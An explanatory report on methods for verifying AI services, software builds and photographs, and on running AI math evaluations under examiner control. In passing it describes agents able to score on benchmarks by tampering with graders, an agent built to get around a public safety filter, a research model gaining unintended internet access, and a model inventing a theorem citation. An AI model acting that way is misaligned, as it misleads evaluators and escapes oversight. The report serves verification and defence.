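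Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a TEE to connect a model to its score on a safety test. A developer may not want to give an auditor the weights, and the auditor may not want the developer to see the questions and train the model on them. Their procedure has three steps:

1. The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's signed report, as the hospital did before releasing its key. The developer then uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions.
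2. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox. It publishes a signed statement in a public log, binding the score to hashes of the model, program and questions.
3. When a user later sends a prompt, a TEE compares the hash of the model it has loaded with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Otherwise the user receives an answer with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

This lets the customer check every answer that comes with a valid statement, even from a closed model, which no comparison of answers can do. It would also catch honest mistakes, such as a developer deploying the wrong version after the audit.

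The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran a quantized Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's Nitro system, which couldn't use a GPU, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU, so a 400-token answer would take nearly four minutes instead of two seconds. At the paper's prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 on the prototype and $0.12 on the GPU, a 48-fold difference. The paper reports the extra cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure is for an ordinary processor, not the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues think a version using GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

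Memory limits also forced them to audit a compressed model, which scored 51% on a general knowledge test, compared with 59% for the full version. A separate step can certify that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two are equally safe.

Users have to trust Amazon, the hardware vendor. Schnabl and colleagues also rely on encrypted memory to stop physical attacks, but the 2026 review of cloud TEEs found that Nitro lacks it. Because the questions are secret, users also have to trust that the auditor and the regulator chose a good test. The hash shows that nobody changed the questions afterwards, but a model can pass a poor test and still be dangerous.

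### Proof that a safety filter ran

Many companies put a guardrail, or safety filter, around an AI agent to block harmful requests and answers, but users can't see whether it is there. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for a developer to prove that the guardrail is there without revealing how the agent works.

The developer runs a public program containing the filter inside a TEE, then loads the private agent into it. All the agent's messages must pass through that program. For each answer, the hardware signs a report with a measurement of the program and a hash of the user's message and the answer. The user compares the measurement with the published code. When Jin and colleagues altered the filter, the report or the answer, the check failed every time.

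The test system, also on Nitro, took 25% to 38% longer to filter and write an answer than an unprotected system. Signing a report added a tenth of a second. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much.

Jin and colleagues warn against advertising this as proof of safety. One of the filters they used, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of what it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public filter and design an agent that gets around it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives misleading advice with a valid proof attached. A flaw in the public program might also let the agent bypass the filter.

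Another gap in the experiment is that Llama Guard ran outside the TEE, which sent it each message through OpenRouter. The signed report therefore shows that the program requested Llama Guard but doesn't show which model answered. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such outside services. The problem is common with agents, which often rely on several companies' tools. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) point out in *When Agents Handle Secrets* that protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest.

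*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this gap by using notarized records of an encrypted connection to show that a particular company's API returned a particular answer and that the agent's operator didn't change it. A notarized request typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one. The method can expose a dishonest middleman, but the user must still trust the company to run the model it names.

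### What each method requires

| Method | What it shows | Cost | What someone must disclose | What the customer still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-word questions (Parikh) | Which known model the service most resembles | $7.20 for 96 services | Nothing | That the provider treats test questions like other requests |
| Surprise scores (*API-TAIL*) | Whether the service gives too many answers that would be unusual for the claimed model | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes of GPU time per service | The weights | That the provider treats test requests like others, and that the test allows for its honest settings |
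| Recomputation (Karvonen and colleagues) | Whether the claimed model and settings would produce nearly the same tokens | One pass through the model for each answer checked | The weights, and usually the seed and the method of picking tokens | That unchecked answers resemble the checked ones |
| Attestable Audits (Schnabl and colleagues) | That the model behind an answer got a certain score on a certain test | 48 times the price of a GPU in the prototype | Hashes and the score | The hardware vendor, and whoever chose the test |
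| Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin and colleagues) | That a public filter program handled an answer | 25% to 38% more time, and a machine 18.5 times as expensive | The filter's code | The hardware vendor, any outside services and the filter's accuracy |
| Notarized connection (Grigor and colleagues) | That a certain API returned an answer | Usually less than three times the time of a direct request | The parts of the exchange that the user needs to check | The company that runs the API |

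The methods that use a TEE work only if the provider volunteers to use them. A company selling Gemma 4 as Llama 4 Maverick would have no reason to install hardware that reports the swap. Parikh could expose the substitution because asking one-word questions doesn't require the provider's permission. But now that the questions are public, a dishonest provider could send them to Maverick and everything else to Gemma. Secret questions would make this harder. A customer with enough bargaining power could also insist on a signed report with every answer, and buy elsewhere if the provider refused.

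## Signed records of origin for software and photographs

Someone who downloads a program is in much the same position as the customer of an AI service, because the program's name and version number are only claims about where it came from. Programmers write source code, which other people can read, and a build translates it into the file that computers run, which is very hard to read. The Reproducible Builds project (2026) points out that anyone may inspect the source of free software, but almost all software reaches users as files built by someone else. A careful reviewer can therefore approve the source without having checked the file that users run.

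### A backdoor that wasn't in the source

The American company SolarWinds makes Orion, network management software that much of the federal government used. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service hacked the company. *SUNSPOT*, by CrowdStrike, a security firm that was helping SolarWinds investigate, describes a malicious tool that the intruders placed in the company's build system. The tool replaced a source file while the system was compiling Orion, which added a backdoor, or hidden way in, to the finished program. A reviewer who read the source at another time would probably have found nothing wrong.

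Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent customers an update containing the intruders' test code in October 2019, and that by February 2020 the intruders were inserting the real backdoor. SolarWinds signed the backdoored software and distributed it as a normal update. The signature was genuine and identified the company that had released the file, but it carried no information about what had happened during the build.

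According to GAO, SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update, though the intruders targeted a smaller group, mainly for espionage. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the intruders started adding the backdoor, and later alerted SolarWinds.

Programmers had known about this kind of danger for decades. Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021) recalls a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson imagined a malicious compiler. A compiler does most of the translating in a build, and a malicious one could add a backdoor to any programs it compiled. Nobody would find the backdoor by reading their source code.

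### What a build service signs

Many projects now build their software on a hosted service such as GitHub Actions. The service can sign a statement, called build provenance, that describes the build. The most widely discussed rules for these statements come from Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA, pronounced "salsa"), a set of guidelines that the software industry developed together.

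In the format that SLSA recommends, a statement about a small project might contain the following:

| Part of the statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the output | A hash of the finished file |
| Source | The main branch of a project called hello-world |
| Exact version of the source | The commit, or saved version, whose identifier begins 7fd1a60b |
| Builder | GitHub's own hosted machines |
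| Settings | Any options that a person outside the build service chose |
| Time | When the build started and finished |

The guidelines also warn that provenance "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it". A user, or a program acting for the user, must check three things. The signature must come from a builder on the user's own list of trusted builders. The hash of the downloaded file must match the one in the statement. The source and settings must be the ones the user expected for that program, and the user should reject the file if the statement contains an unfamiliar setting.

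Hardware attestation identifies the program a machine has loaded, whereas build provenance describes how that program was made. Provenance is useful because users can rely on a few build services instead of the thousands of developers allowed to upload packages. A security engineer can study one service closely, and software can then check every file the service produces.

### Three build levels

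SLSA's *Build* defines three levels above zero, where a project promises nothing:

| Level | Requirement | Main protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of the build exists, perhaps unsigned | Catches mistakes, such as building from the wrong version of the source | Anyone can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted service generates and signs the record | Exposes tampering after the build | Forgery takes a deliberate attack, which may still be easy |
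| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Prevents tampering during the build | Someone may compromise the service itself |

Level 2 will deter an employee who could lose their job for evading the controls, but it may not stop a determined criminal. Level 3 usually requires significant changes to the build service.

SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks that its framework could have prevented, but its explanation states only that the higher levels would have made the attack more difficult. The weaker claim is easier to defend because Level 3 doesn't cover a compromised build platform, and the SolarWinds intruders were inside the build system.

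A SLSA level also applies to one build, not to the components that go into it. A program can reach Level 3 while containing a component with no provenance, a gap like the one between the heparin refinery and its suppliers. This limit is deliberate, because if every component had to reach a level first, projects could improve only in sequence, starting with the components furthest upstream.

It can also be unclear who decided that a service meets a level. *Proven, not promised*, from Chainguard, a company that sells hardened software, observes that SLSA has no universal certification programme. SLSA's own advice allows for this. In one example, a user chooses to trust a builder only to Level 2, although it claims Level 3.

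### Valid attestations on malicious packages

TanStack is a family of free tools for building websites, which developers download from npm, the registry for JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages to npm. The attestations, or signed records of origin, for these versions were cryptographically valid because the attackers' code had run inside TanStack's legitimate build pipeline.

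The packages stole cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the keys programmers use to log in to other machines, according to GitHub's *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), the official security advisory. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists known use in ransomware campaigns. One victim was Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. It had the security firm Mandiant investigate, and Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code delivered to Grafana's users.

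According to SLSA's maintainers, the attestations on the malicious packages had valid signatures, but several reports were wrong to call them Level 3. The provenance built into npm meets Level 2, which requires a hosted service and an authentic record but not isolation. Level 3 is supposed to prevent tampering during a build, so valid Level 3 attestations on these packages would have seriously undermined the whole scheme.

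Level 3 does require that one build cannot affect another, including through stored files that they share, and that no build can reach the credentials that sign the record. The maintainers conclude that TanStack's build platform did not enforce these rules and that a platform which did would have prevented this attack. There is little reason to doubt their conclusion, despite their interest in defending their standard, because it follows fairly directly from the rules.

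Level 2 still helps against an outsider who registers an impostor package under a similar name, because the outsider can't produce provenance from the real project's source. It failed here because the attacker was working inside the real project's pipeline. The attestations correctly listed the builder, the repository and the build procedure, so a user who made all three recommended checks would have accepted the malicious files.

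Even a perfect Level 3 record doesn't show that the code that ran was what the developers intended. The build service can attest that it built a particular package from a particular source, but it can't determine whether that source was written in good faith, contains known vulnerabilities or includes a malicious component. The maintainers also acknowledge that the misconfiguration that began the TanStack incident is outside SLSA's scope, and that attackers can use the same mistake to do other kinds of damage.

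On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared build procedure instead of writing their own. Users then need to trust whoever controls the shared procedure, rather than each developer's procedure.

Some of the remaining gaps concern the source code, for which SLSA has added a separate set of levels. These cover evidence such as who approved a change and whether the project enforced its review rules. A company could refuse packages that lack this evidence, which would hinder an attacker who had broken into a developer's account. A reviewer could still approve bad code by mistake.

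### Who noticed, and how quickly

People who examined the packages found the malware. According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), republished by traeai, the malicious versions appeared in two batches, at 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, and an outside researcher posted a full technical description at about 19:50. Detection therefore took about 24 to 30 minutes. The postmortem's summary gives "within 20 minutes" and credits a researcher at the security company StepSecurity, but its timeline names someone else. TanStack published the postmortem on the day of the attack, which may explain the discrepancies.

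The first public report listed 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack's developers acknowledged it about ten minutes later, and by around 21:00 they had scanned all 295 of their packages and begun marking the bad versions as deprecated. They couldn't delete most of those versions, because npm doesn't let developers withdraw a package that other packages depend on. Only npm's security team could remove the files, and according to the postmortem, this left them available to install for hours longer.

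Security companies claim to have detected the attack faster. *TanStack and the provenance gap* reports that one of them, Socket, flagged the packages within six minutes. TanStack's postmortem doesn't confirm this, but it mentions that Socket phoned shortly after TanStack's developers had begun to respond. According to heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*, Socket also links the attack to a campaign that began in late April and suspects a group called TeamPCP.

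TanStack had no internal alerts that caught the attack, and its team learned of it from a third party. According to the project's postmortem, the team was lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made it easier to notice. SLSA's maintainers suggest automatically checking for packages published during failed build runs. Both build runs involved in the attack failed, yet npm received packages while they were running, so this check could have exposed the attack within minutes. A more careful attacker might not leave such a mismatch, however.

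Another defence is to set development tools to refuse any version less than, say, four days old. That would have avoided the TanStack packages without anyone reading an attestation. But waiting works only because somebody else is inspecting new packages in the meantime, and it delays urgent fixes.

### Building the program again

Build provenance is one service's account of one build. If a build is reproducible, other people can repeat it and check whether they get the same file. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026), a talk about the free operating system Debian, uses the project's standard definition, under which a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies of the result.

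If three organisations each build a program on separate machines and get a file with the same hash as the official one, an attacker who altered the official build must have altered the other three in exactly the same way. The volunteers who compiled the Riemann proof relied on the same reasoning. SLSA's maintainers think independent rebuilding would also have caught the TanStack attack, because a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages. Someone would still have had to finish the comparison before developers installed the packages.

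Identical files are hard to produce. Many builds write the current time into the file, so a build on Tuesday differs from one on Monday even though the program does the same thing. Others include the name of the build folder. Levsen's list of common causes is mostly timestamps. Developers have to remove all these differences before they can learn anything from comparing hashes.

Coverage now varies enormously:

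| Software | What the rebuilders tried | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's testing version | Packages for ordinary PCs, as of May 9, 2026 | 97.2% |
| Debian's stable version | The same | 95.6% |
| Security updates for the stable version | The same | 82.7% |
| F-Droid, a collection of Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had been reproducible when they came out | About 78% |
| PyPI, the main registry of Python packages | Popular releases | 15.4% with one rebuilding tool, 19.1% with another |

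The Debian figures are impressive for a collection of tens of thousands of packages. The lower figure for security updates reflects only 15 problem packages, but a gap there matters more because people install these updates in a hurry.

Debian also changed its rules on May 9. Rudra (2026), in *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, reports the change as a hard requirement for the next release. Levsen's slides describe a narrower rule, which blocks new packages that aren't reproducible and existing packages that have stopped being reproducible. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and the release team can make exceptions on request. Levsen sees full coverage as a political decision for Debian rather than a technical problem.

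The F-Droid result comes from a study by Nanni, Malka and colleagues, which Reproducible Builds summarises. The researchers could rebuild 83% of the app versions, and 94% of those came out identical, so they reproduced about 78% of all the versions exactly. Missing components caused most of the failures. All these apps had passed the test once, so a check that anyone can perform today may become impossible within a few years if nobody keeps the old components.

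The same report summarises *No Snake Oil*, in which Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular Python releases. Few rebuilds were identical, so they wrote a tool that ignores differences it can show to be unimportant. Counting only rebuilds from equivalent source, it accepted 60.2% of one rebuilder's packages and 78.9% of the other's. This is a sensible compromise, but it requires users to trust the tool's rules about which differences matter, whereas anyone can check whether two hashes match.

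Rebuilders also need to know exactly which source to use, and developers' labels are unreliable. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied 2,984 Python packages and found that matching a release to its source by version label failed for about 15% of them.

### Agreement between rebuilders

The argument from agreement depends on the rebuilders being independent. SLSA warns that if they all run the same flawed software, one attack may compromise them all. Levsen asks the audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???", and invites others to set up their own rebuilders. Debian has five or six installations, but counting independent rebuilders is awkward. In Reproducible Builds' *debian-repro-status 0.4.0 released (also, debian:sid container userland 100% reproducible)*, a developer considered displaying how many parties had reproduced a package but hesitated because three web addresses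 might belong to only two operators.

Rebuilders who all use a compromised compiler of the kind Thompson described could also agree on a bad result. A reader commenting on Schneier's post quotes a solution from David Wheeler's doctoral thesis. Suppose a team suspects its compiler A, whose source code looks clean. The team compiles that source with a second, unrelated compiler to produce a new compiler, B. B should behave as the source specifies, though its file will differ from A's because a different compiler made it. The team then uses B to compile the same source again. If A came from that source, the result should match A bit for bit. This still requires a trusted component, as another reader objected, but the second compiler only has to be free of a backdoor that would produce the same change, which is much easier to believe of an unrelated program.

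None of this helps if the malicious code is in the source, because every rebuilder would reproduce the same backdoor. Levsen concedes that reproducing insecure software does not make it secure. A matching rebuild shows only that a program came from its stated source, while proof-carrying code can show that a program obeys a safety rule.

Commercial software is a harder case, because outsiders can't rebuild a program whose source they can't see. A company could give its source to several independent firms or run several independent build systems itself, but SLSA describes the first option as unacceptable in many cases and the second as probably too expensive. SolarWinds' customers would therefore have depended on the company's willingness to pay for rebuilds. For this reason, SLSA allows verified rebuilding as one way to meet its requirements but doesn't make it mandatory.

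### Cameras that sign photographs

Nobody can rebuild a photograph, because the moment it shows has passed. A newspaper that receives a picture of a protest can look for signs of editing, but evidence of where the picture came from has to start with the camera.

Canon and Nikon have built cameras that follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Nikon's manual, the camera can record its model, when the picture was taken, and who took it. The photographer first downloads a digital certificate from Nikon's cloud service. The camera then signs the record together with a hash of the image, and a newspaper can use the certificate to check the signature. If someone has since changed the picture or the record, the check fails.

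A valid signature on a photograph is supposed to show that a particular camera captured the image, not that the scene was real. A photographer who stages a protest with actors gets the same valid signature as one who covers a real protest, so a newspaper still has to ask who was there and what happened.

Nikon introduced its Authenticity Service on August 27, 2025, in an update for the Z6III camera, and aimed it mainly at news organisations and creators whose work requires a high level of trust. Eight days later, the company confirmed a problem after photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Z6III could put a valid signature on an image it hadn't captured. Nikon Rumors published the company's notice suspending the service in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). Nikon then stopped issuing certificates, and Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image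 authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the company decided to revoke every certificate it had issued.

This was a quick response, but revocation works only if the people checking photographs look for it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that online checking tools didn't test whether a camera's certificate was still valid, although they could have. heise online's *Photo news* adds that other checking sites kept accepting the falsified images. Cameras that hadn't reconnected to Nikon's cloud also kept signing new pictures. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) argued that Nikon couldn't fix all of this by itself because it didn't control the checking tools.

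The hospital that rented a server also had to keep its checks up to date, but protecting its own patients gave it a reason to do so. A reader who pastes a picture into a free checking website probably doesn't know what the site tests.

Revoking every certificate also hurts honest photographers, whose genuine pictures lose their proof of origin along with the false ones. A trusted timestamp can sometimes preserve that proof. If somebody steals a camera's signing key on June 10, a newspaper can still accept a signed photograph whose hash an independent service recorded on June 1, because the thief didn't yet have the key. The camera's own date isn't enough, since a thief with the key could sign a false one. Timestamps would have helped less with the Z6III, because the flaw was apparently present from the day the service began, so no signed picture predated it.

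In May 2026, Canon announced a system for news organisations that issues certificates, manages provenance records, checks a picture's history and includes trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026). The system supports two cameras, the EOS R1 and the EOS R5 Mark II, and Canon is offering it first in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

Nikon's current position is unclear. In its reports, heise expected a full solution to require another Z6III update, for which Nikon had given no date. Nikon Rumors' *Tag Archives* list nothing about the vulnerability after the revocation notice. The service may have resumed without a post there, but a picture editor who receives a signed Z6III photograph should check the certificate's status before relying on it.

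## AI agents run under the examiner's control

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students. That was enough for an unofficial gold medal. Mathematicians could read the proofs and grade them, but the organisers had no record of how the companies had produced them. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* quotes the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organisers couldn't validate the companies' methods or confirm how much computing power they had used, "whether there was any human involvement", or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

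The article's author, the mathematician Emily Riehl, points out that companies often have a model write several solutions and submit the one it rates best. This can make a large difference. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

so a model that could reliably pick out its correct proofs would succeed 83% of the time. Someone grading the submitted proof can't tell whether it was the only attempt or the best of five.

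A year later, ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reported the first perfect scores by AI, from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), companies received the problems only after the human contestants had sat the exam, and had to answer by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said it submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading and that the test strictly prohibited human intervention. The organisers controlled when the companies saw the problems, but Xiaohongshu was still vouching for its own staff's compliance with the ban on intervention.

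### Ten problems and no supervision

The First Proof project started out with the same weakness. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), which posed ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each, and none of the answers had appeared online or in a talk, so a model couldn't have learned them in training or found them by searching. They encrypted the answers and gave everyone about a week to try the questions. They asked that participants ideally share complete transcripts, but they planned no formal grading and said the questions weren't yet a benchmark.

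The AI companies did much better than everyone else. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that the best public models solved only two of the ten problems in the team's own tests. Amateurs and professional mathematicians then solved one more using scaffolds, programs that call models many times and have them check each other's work. Five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct. Google DeepMind's mathematics system, Aletheia, seemed to have six correct proofs, though experts disagreed about one. Together the two companies at least partly solved eight of the problems.

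The companies may have had better unreleased models or better scaffolds, or mathematicians may have helped. Nobody outside Google could check its statement that its method involved "absolutely no human intervention", though it may well be true.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes "limited human supervision" of the model. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry a strategy that had looked fruitful. They also asked it to expand parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. The model was still in training. It solved two problems at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training went on, so the total of five doesn't show what any one version could do in a single attempt. OpenAI conceded that its process was not as clean as it would like in "a properly controlled evaluation".

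Abouzaid and colleagues wanted to know what AI systems could do "without an expert in the loop", but they couldn't learn this from the proofs, even correct ones.

### The organisers take over

For the second round, as Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Proof Second Batch*, the organisers ran every system themselves.

| | First round, February 2026 | Second round, June 2026 |
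|---|---|---|
| Who could enter | Anyone | Public models, and scaffolds that used only public models |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | The organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours |
| Attempts | As many as the entrants liked | One, with no further interaction |
| Records | Transcripts requested | Answers, logs and scaffold code published |
| Grading | Informal online discussion | Two or three expert referees for each solution |

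For each system, the organisers rented a fresh cloud computer, copied the system's code and the ten problems onto it, and started the run. The system could send requests to AI models and fetch things like published papers, but nobody except the operator could connect to the computer from outside. When the program finished or reached 24 hours, the organisers collected the answers and logs and shut the computer down. The rented computers cost less than $35 in total, excluding the AI companies' charges for their models.

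Abouzaid and colleagues call the autonomy of these runs "near-guaranteed", which seems about right. The models ran on the AI companies' machines, where the organisers couldn't see what happened. But OpenAI's model took 5.8 hours over nine of the problems, or about 39 minutes each, which would have left very little time for a person to secretly supply a proof of an unpublished result in, say, stochastic analysis.

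The organisers also tried to keep the problems secret. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies from March to September, and they tested their problems on public models only under an arrangement in which the companies kept no data. None of the models in these early tests solved any of the ten problems within the 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped two other candidate problems because a solution followed quickly from published work. They had looked for problems that would be hard for AI, so the final scores don't estimate how often AI can solve whatever problem a mathematician happens to have.

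### What 30 referees found

Thirty mathematicians graded the solutions, most of them over two days at Harvard. They knew each system only by a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger. A solution passed if the editors judged it essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. When referees were unsure how serious a mathematical error was, the organisers told them to call it minor only if they'd trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

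| System | Built by | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich, Aarhus University and an independent researcher | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | University of California, Los Angeles | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | The same model, with one prompt per problem | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton University | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | About $1,014 |

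On seven of the ten problems, at least one system passed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who worked on the UCLA system, warns against reading this as a 70% score for any single system.

On Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ProofCouncil found a proof that differed from the human one and established something slightly stronger along the way. All three referees rated it essentially flawless. On Problem 4, ChatGPT easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The paper contains no such theorem. ChatGPT had made up a result essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove.

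Problem 2 was a variation on a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had answered in a recent paper. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. Two reused the paper's labels without citing it, and one of these, ProofCouncil, followed parts of it line by line. The third cited it only as background. One referee, apparently Schwartz himself, found it "pretty shocking" that a solution cited older papers but not his. The solutions still passed because the organisers had decided that poor citation alone shouldn't fail a correct proof.

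Running the systems under supervision did not make their proofs easier to check. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that Mohammed Abouzaid considered "how hard it is to check these solutions" one of the main findings. Thirty people worked for two days on 39 solutions, which is about a day and a half of expert time per solution. If the systems had written their proofs in Lean, a proof checker could have checked them much faster, but it wouldn't have detected the missing citations.

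The records the organisers published also show faults in the test itself, which readers could not otherwise allow for. ProofCouncil has no answer to Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the program ran out of time. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed. The referees passed ChatGPT's answer to the same problem, but that answer came from a separate retry, so the two systems weren't treated quite alike. On the nine problems that both answered, ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT four. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of the calls made by its system, Momus, so Momus may be better than its score.

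### Who stayed out

The stricter rules reduced the number of entrants. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and three academic groups agreed to the rules. Anthropic donated money but didn't enter a model. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) adds that the rules excluded Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos because neither was public.

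This was partly the organisers' choice. According to Moskowitz, they turned down offers to test companies' internal models because they wanted to inform mathematicians about systems anyone could use. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs informal AI tests, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the internal models tested, to find out "where the actual frontier currently is". Both aims are reasonable, but they need different tests. The second round's results are useful to a mathematician deciding whether to pay for ChatGPT, but less useful to someone worried about how fast AI is advancing, because the companies' best systems weren't included.

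OpenAI's and Anthropic's donations could look like a conflict of interest. The organisers say the companies attached no conditions and none of the money went to the editors or directors. The referees didn't know whose solutions they were reading, which limits what a donor could gain.

By October, more companies were willing to take part. In the third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems, again for 24 hours with no human input. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine for $1,888, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. Together, the systems solved all ten. A system built on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, cost about $2,000 and made major errors in every answer. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) also lists an entry from Anthropic called Siege, which left some problems unanswered. That may have been sensible, since the organisers had begun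 to deduct points for wrong answers to discourage them.

First Proof reports that ProofCouncil answered two more problems correctly than in the previous round. By the editors' verdicts it was three more, so the organisers have apparently given it credit for the lost Problem 6. *From Solvers to Research* cautions against pooling the two rounds because the problems and the scoring had changed. The rise is probably real, given how much the models had changed since June, but ten problems per round are too few to measure it precisely.

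Entrants can also run the old problems themselves, which raises the same doubts as the first round. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their system, Ansatz, passed all ten problems from the second round. Several of them had worked on the UCLA entry, which passed five under the organisers' control. But an AI model judged nine of the ten passes, the tenth was a partial result, and some of the results came from continued searches rather than one attempt. The human solutions had also been online since June. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their results differ from expert validation. Ansatz may be much better than the earlier system, but the increase from five to ten could also come from a more lenient grader and more time.

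In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts OpenAI had used. OpenAI did at least disclose how many problems it had tried. It reported progress on 372 of about 4,000, or 9%, which gives a very different impression of the model than the 372 successes alone.

### What an examiner can fix

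The computers that First Proof rented were a fairly open kind of sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what an AI agent can reach. An examiner who controls the sandbox can rule out several ordinary explanations for a good score:

| Condition | What the examiner can do | What a high score might otherwise reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Give every agent the same software | Better tools |
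| Network access | Block websites, or record which ones the agent visits | An answer from the web |
| Time and computing power | Set the same limits for everyone | A bigger budget |
| Attempts | Accept only the first answer | The best of many tries |
| Grading | Keep the answers and the grading program out of the agent's reach | Access to the answers, or interference with the grading |

Researchers normally use the internet, so an agent without network access faces a less realistic task. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a compromise. The study tested whether AI agents could find the errors that First Proof's referees had found in the second round's solutions. The agents could search the web, but the researchers blocked First Proof's website and GitHub, where the referees' reports were, and afterwards reviewed the list of sites the agents had visited.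 The review was useful because the researchers could block only the copies of the reports they knew about.

An agent may also gain more access than the examiner intended. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access.

Even the size of the computer can affect an agent's score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) points out that the top models are often only a few percentage points apart on programming tests. In the company's experiments, scores differed by more than that between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. If two companies reported honest scores for their models, the ranking could still depend on which company had used the bigger machine.

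### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Examiners mark exam papers somewhere else, after the candidates have gone home. Tests for AI agents don't always separate the work from the grading in this way. An agent might work on a program inside a sandbox, and then a grading program runs tests and records a score. If the agent can read the tests or change files that the grader relies on, it may be able to get a good score without doing the task.

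In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reported that eight agent benchmarks had similar weaknesses, which made it possible to score highly on all of them without solving the tasks. This doesn't show that any company obtained its published scores that way, but anyone comparing agents by their scores on these benchmarks had wrongly assumed that a high score required solving the tasks. The barrier between the agent and the grader inside the sandbox had failed, although the sandbox may have been secure against the outside world.

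The examiner can repair a benchmark once someone finds the weakness, but the old scores remain in circulation. Transcripts let people go back and see what an agent did to get its score.

### 21,730 runs and their transcripts

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) presents a common test harness, software that runs many agents on many benchmarks in the same way. The harness spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. Kapoor, Stroebl and their colleagues used it for 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering programming, science, web browsing and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each.

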